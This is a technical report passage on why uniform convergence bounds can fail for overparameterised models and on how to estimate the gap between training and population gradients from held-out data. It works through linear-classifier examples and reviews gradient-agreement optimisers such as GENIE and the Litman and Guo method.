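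In one experiment, five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer were trained on n examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using SGD on one example at a time. Training continued until the networks classified 99% of the training examples by a wide margin. As n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two norm-based bounds on that error rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the distance of the weights from their starting values and the size of the weight matrices both grew with n. Sixteen times as many examples cut the error by a factor of about 3.3 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least about 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

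Their theorem uses the most favourable form of uniform convergence. We may discard any collection of training sets with total probability δ. We then take all the models that the algorithm produces from the remaining training sets, and bound the loss gap for every pairing of one of these models with one of these training sets. The following example uses n = 10,000.

1. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, and a noise part. The label y is +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n = 0.01. The noise part has 10 million independent normal coordinates and a squared length of about 32.
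2. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one step of size 1 on each example to raise y⟨w, x⟩. It ends at w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes exactly 4 to y⟨w, x⟩, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The classifier is wrong about 4 times in 100,000.
4. On a training example, the noise part also meets its own copy inside w, which adds 32. The total is about 36.
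5. Now reverse the sign of the noise part in every training example. The 32 becomes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all 10,000 examples wrong.

The reversed training set has the same distribution as the original. If we discard at most a quarter of all training sets, at least half of them remain along with their reversed versions. So some remaining set produces a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example wrong in the reversed version of that set, which also remains. The loss gap for that pair is almost 1, so no choice of discarded sets gives a useful bound.

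Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to separate two classes, which lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples n grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting set has the same distribution as the training set, but the trained network misclassified all of it.

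Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence bounds fail for particular constructions, demonstrate the failure in the sphere experiment, and only conjecture it for deep networks in general. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes it as proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning. The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorem that classification is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability concerns a whole class of problems, while the failure concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

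### The same example with gradients

The theorem concerns classification error and a margin-based version of it. We can see what carries over to gradients by using the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), in the same linear example. Its gradient on one data point is −c·y·x, where c is close to 1 if the classifier is badly wrong and close to 0 if it is confidently right.

On the reversed set, c is almost 1 for every example, and the average gradient has length 6/√n = 0.06. On new examples, c averages about 0.03, and the population gradient has length about 0.0006. The training gradient on the original set is almost zero, so the true gap there is about 0.0006. A two-sided uniform bound must also cover the reversed set, so it must be at least about 0.06, a hundred times the true gap.

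The bound on the gradient gap, 6/√n, shrinks as n grows, whereas the uniform bound on the loss gap stays near 1. The loss bound doesn't shrink because the weights have length 6√n = 600, and a small error in slope adds up to a large error in loss over that distance. But the gradient bound of 0.06 is still useless here, because the population gradient is at most about 0.02 long at every w.

### Replies to the argument

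The argument's first weakness is that it covers only two-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. In the pair that breaks the bound, the training loss is above the population loss, which doesn't undermine a guarantee that the population loss is low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that no such construction can work against a one-sided bound. Every collected model has a low population loss, so the population loss can't exceed the training loss by much.

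One-sided bounds can fail in other problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for a linear regression with many features of low variance. Among predictors no longer than the shortest one that fits the data, the largest excess of population loss over training loss grows without limit, even though learning is possible. For gradients, the one-sided quantity is ‖∇F‖ − ‖∇F_S‖, which is at most 0.0006 in the linear classifier above. The covering and random-sign arguments in this report don't benefit from this small value, because they bound the length of the difference between the two gradients.

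Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead restrict the bound to predictors with zero training error. This removes the damaging pairs, since the classifier in question has 100% error on the reversed set. For linear regression with normal inputs of covariance Σ, they show that every predictor of length at most B that fits the data exactly has population risk at most about

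B²·tr(Σ)/n.

Fitting noisy labels requires a predictor of length about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/tr(Σ)), where σ² is the label noise. Substituting this length for B gives a risk bound of about (σ + ‖w*‖·√(tr(Σ)/n))². If σ² = ‖w*‖² = 0.5 and tr(Σ) = 0.01n, the bound is 0.605, compared with an unavoidable risk of 0.5.

This reply carries over to gradients. For a population risk with smoothness constant L, ‖∇F(w)‖² is at most 2L(F(w) − inf F), so an upper bound on the risk of a model that fits its training data exactly also bounds its gradient gap. In the example, the excess of 0.105 gives a gap of at most 0.65 if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1, since L is then 2 for this loss. The bound's correction factors tend to 1, but with a constant of up to 66 they can still add about 20% at a million examples. The theorem covers only linear regression with normal inputs. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason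 why the inputs must be normal, but they leave the extension open.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, concede that uniform convergence fails for the trained model in overparameterised regression and apply it to a substitute model instead. The substitute is the smallest-norm predictor that fits the training inputs after the noise is removed from their labels. The trained model's loss gap is then the sum of three parts: the difference between the two models' population losses, the substitute's loss gap, and the difference between the two models' training losses. Only the substitute's loss gap needs a uniform bound. The corresponding step for gradients uses L-smoothness, which implies that the gradient gaps at w and at a substitute v differ by at most 2L‖w − v‖, but this is of little use when the models are far apart. In the linear classifier, removing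 the noise part of w barely changes its predictions on new data but moves the weights by about 570.

The later paper *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies other settings in which models perform well on new data although uniform convergence fails. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested stability as an alternative, but according to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), classical stability bounds can also be vacuous for large models that fit their training data exactly. The value of 2 in the table above is an example.

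### Estimating the gap from held-out data

Measurement avoids these difficulties because it concerns only one model. Draw m held-out examples and let h be their average gradient at the trained w. Since w does not depend on these examples, the calculation for a fixed w is valid again:

E‖h‖² = ‖∇F(w)‖² + σ²(w)/m.

The last term is sampling noise, which always pushes the result upwards. At the training minimum of the running example, σ² = 100 and the squared population gradient averages 0.01. With m = 1,000, the squared norm of h averages 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, which is eleven times the true value.

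The noise enters because each example's gradient is multiplied by itself. Products of gradients from different examples don't have this problem. If h₁ and h₂ are the average gradients of two separate held-out batches, they are independent and each has mean ∇F(w), so

E⟨h₁, h₂⟩ = ‖∇F(w)‖².

*Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) describes this two-batch estimator. Averaging over all pairs of different examples uses the data better. Writing gᵢ for the gradient on the i-th held-out example, the all-pairs average is

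(‖g₁ + … + g_m‖² − Σ‖gᵢ‖²) / (m(m − 1)).

This equals ‖h‖² − s²/m, where s² is the sample variance of the gᵢ (with divisor m − 1), summed over coordinates. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) gives the same s²/m, coordinate by coordinate, as an unbiased estimate of the variance of a minibatch gradient.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, the variance of the all-pairs estimate is

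4·∇FᵀΣ∇F/m + 2·tr(Σ²)/(m(m − 1)).

In the running example Σ is the identity, and with m = 1,000 the standard deviation is about 0.015, which is larger than the quantity we want to measure. Using two batches of 500 instead would raise it to 0.021. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 45,000 held-out examples.

The number of parameters affects this formula only through Σ. With a total variance of 100, a squared gradient of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is below 0.0001 if the noise is spread evenly over 10 million directions, but at least 0.14 if it lies in a single direction.

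To estimate the gap itself, compute the full training gradient at w and compare it with two held-out batches:

⟨∇F_S(w) − h₁, ∇F_S(w) − h₂⟩.

Given the training set, the expected value is exactly ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖². Putting all m held-out examples in one batch gives the estimate ‖∇F_S(w) − h‖² − s²/m, where h is the mean of their gradients and s² is the sample variance of those gradients, summed over coordinates. This estimate has the same expected value and less variance.

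A simpler measurement can test whether the descent inequality guarantees progress. The guarantee requires ‖∇F‖² to exceed the squared gap, and the difference between these two is 2⟨∇F, ∇F_S⟩ − ‖∇F_S‖². This difference is linear in ∇F, so we can replace ∇F with h without any correction.

### Common mistakes

Several procedures look like measurements of the gap but estimate something else.

Comparing a minibatch gradient with the full training gradient measures minibatch noise. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the expected squared size of this noise for a batch of B examples drawn without replacement, which is (n − B)/(n − 1) · Γ/B, where Γ is the variance of the per-example gradients within the training set. With B = 100 in the running example, this is 0.99, while the squared gap between the training and population gradients is 0.01.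 The norm test in *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for training, also can't measure this gap when examples are reused. The test constrains the distance from a minibatch gradient to the population gradient, but its practical version uses only minibatch statistics, which can't detect an error that all the training examples share.

Splitting the training set in two does not give independent gradient estimates, because w depends on both halves. At the training minimum of the running example, the half-gradients are exact opposites, so their inner product is negative. It averages −0.01, while the true squared population gradient averages +0.01.

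*Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* notes that setting negative estimates to zero stabilises training but adds bias. If the true gradient in the running example were zero, the estimate from 1,000 held-out examples would average about 0.006 under this rule.

**Choosing w with the held-out data.** As with a held-out loss, the final estimate then needs new examples.

Dropout, data augmentation and weight decay all change the gradient, so the training and held-out gradients must be computed with the same settings for each.

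Gradient noise with heavy tails can have infinite variance, in which case a correction of σ²/m can't be used. Products of gradients from separate examples are still unbiased, but their variance may also be infinite. The minibatch bound in *Muon Converges under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) shrinks with batch size at the same slow rate as the heavy-tailed bound on the gap.

If we can't spare a permanent held-out set, we can use cross-validation. We split the data into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out a different part, and apply the all-pairs formula to each model on the part it left out. The average of the ten results estimates the expected squared population gradient after training on 90% of the data.

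### Experiments on gradient agreement

Several groups use the agreement between gradients on different examples to predict performance on new data. The one-step generalisation ratio, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares how much one gradient step lowers the loss on fresh test data and on the data that supplied the gradient. To first order in the step size, a step on a fresh sample of n examples lowers the loss on that sample by η(‖∇F‖² + σ²/n) on average, and the loss on another sample by η‖∇F‖². The ratio is therefore

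R = ‖∇F‖² / (‖∇F‖² + σ²/n).

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, restate the formula for each parameter using its gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean of the parameter's gradient divided by the gradient's variance. In the running example, R is 0.9999 at distance 10 from the true mean and 0.5 when ‖∇F‖² has fallen to 0.01.

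The formula assumes that w is independent of the sample, so it is unreliable when training reuses data. In the running example, suppose full-batch descent starts from distance 10 with η = 0.1. After 44 steps, the formula gives about 0.66, but the actual ratio of the two expected decreases is 0.99. After 100 steps, the formula gives 0.5, but the actual ratio is −2.8, so further training raises the population risk.

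Cho and colleagues turn the ratio into an optimiser, GENIE, which rescales each parameter's gradient so that all parameters contribute equally to the ratio. They report that GENIE outperforms established optimisers on five benchmarks where the test images come from a domain absent from training. These experiments do not compare training gradients with held-out ones. In theory, GENIE also doesn't always have a higher ratio than plain SGD. For two parameters with gradient variances 100 and 1, signal-to-noise ratios 0.01 and 0, and n = 100, their formulas give a ratio of 0.50 for plain SGD and 0.33 for GENIE.

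*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021) bounds the loss gap using gradient dispersion, the expected squared distance between a batch gradient and a population mean gradient. In its experiments, dispersion fell, rose and fell again over the epochs, and the valley appeared to separate a phase of learning general patterns from a phase of memorising examples. Dynamic gradient clipping reduced the memorisation. But dispersion includes minibatch noise as well as the gap between training and population gradients, and the noise can be much larger.

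#### SGD as a bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by resampling the sample we have. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) argue in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD does something similar, because the spread of its minibatch gradients reflects how much the gradient would change with new data.

The toy problem has 30 functions of two variables. Each has a minimum at (7, 7) and a second minimum or maximum at one of eight other points. A training set consists of 30 draws from these functions with replacement, so a false minimum can appear in the training loss by chance. In one example, the false minimum at (7, 1) was deeper and broader than the true one, and the training gradients around it were smaller. SGD still settled at (7, 7), where the individual functions' gradients varied less. Over 100 starting points, the average test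 loss was 5.33 for SGD and between 11 and 14 for gradient descent with and without added random noise.

They also added penalties on gradient variability to SGD. In a sparse regression with 40 examples and 100 inputs, combining two such penalties gave a best test loss 14% lower than using one. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, adding one penalty lowered the test loss of a convolutional network trained for 400 epochs when the penalty strength was small, but training took about 2.2 times as long.

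The theory behind the penalties is weaker than these results. The main lemma approximates the expected loss gap by ½·tr(H·V), where H is the training Hessian and V measures how far the solution moves when one example changes. In the running example this approximation gives 0.000001, but the true loss gap is d/n = 0.01. The lemma assumes that the average training gradient is small, but its proof needs the gradient on a single example to be small. At z̄, a single-example gradient has length 10. Where the network fits every example exactly, the approximation is better justified, but all training gradients are then zero, so their spread gives no information about the gap.

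#### Leave-one-out agreement within a batch

Litman and Guo (2026) make the largest claim in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They say they obtain an "exact population-risk objective" from one training run, without validation data, for any architecture, loss or optimiser. They treat each example in a batch of b as a test point for a step on the other b − 1. The average reduction in the test point's loss is η times the average inner product between the gradients of different examples in the batch, plus terms of order η². For plain gradient steps this is the estimator above, computed on training data. Their optimiser then updates a parameter only if the square of its mean gradient over the batch exceeds the variance of that gradient across examples divided by b − 1.

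The result is exact only to first order in the step size, and only if the batch is independent of the data the optimiser has already used. Litman and Guo note that training for several epochs breaks this independence, and they offer corrections for that case.

The error can be large. The earlier loss ½(1 − bⱼ)² + ½(a − bⱼ)² has one shared parameter a and one parameter bⱼ for each of 100n possible examples. If we hold a at zero and train the others, bⱼ reaches ½ for every training example. When we then release a, every training example has slope −½ with respect to a, so the gradients agree perfectly and the estimated rate of improvement is 0.25. On the population, where about 99% of the bⱼ are still zero, the slope is only −0.005 and the true rate is 0.0025. Once a passes 0.005, each further increase raises the population risk, but the batch gradients still agree. Litman and Guo's rule would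 have prevented this if we had used it from the start, because a parameter that only one example in the batch affects never exceeds the threshold, but the rule can't detect memorisation that has already happened.

The optimiser did well in experiments. A small transformer trained on a quarter of the cases of division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. A network solving a differential equation from noisy starting data reached a target error in 2.4 times fewer steps. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned with DPO on preferences of which 30% were deliberately reversed, reached an accuracy of 0.641 instead of 0.566. The division task reuses about 2,300 examples for thousands of steps, so the fresh-batch result doesn't cover it. These comparisons show that filtering gradients by agreement can help,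 but testing the claim about population risk would require comparing the estimate with held-out gradients during training.

### What a tight bound leaves out

A model can be poor even when its population gradient is small and has been measured precisely. In the linear classifier with 10,000 examples, the logistic population gradient has length 0.01 at w = 0, where the model can only guess. After training, the classifier is almost always right and the gradient has length 0.0006. A guarantee that the length is at most 0.01 would not distinguish the two models.

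The gradient's scale is also arbitrary. If we write w = 10v and train v, every gradient becomes ten times larger without any change in the predictions. At some points, the gradient is zero regardless of the data. The sparse-regression model of Lan and colleagues multiplies two weights for each input, so its gradient is zero when all weights are zero. The gradient gap is therefore zero there, and the model predicts zero for every input. Gradient domination would exclude such points, but this model doesn't satisfy it there.

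A small gap between training and population also doesn't ensure a good fit to either. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Three observations, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, fit both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which predict 0 and 9 respectively at x = 0. Each belongs to a different class of 361 functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both. The bound can't show which class contains a good predictor, and a small class without one will have a high training loss.

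Finally, F averages over the distribution that supplied the training data. A spam filter trained on last year's email has a small gradient gap with respect to last year's email. Let F_use be the risk in actual use. Then

‖∇F_use(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ + ‖∇F_use(w) − ∇F(w)‖,

and more training data from the old distribution does nothing to the last term. If the true mean in the running example moves by a distance of 1 after training, the excess risk at z̄ rises from 0.005 to about 0.505, and it would still be 0.5 with infinitely many training examples. A held-out set from the old distribution would show no change. The estimators above do detect the shift if we take h₁ and h₂ from labelled examples collected in use, since their expected values then involve ∇F_use in place of ∇F.
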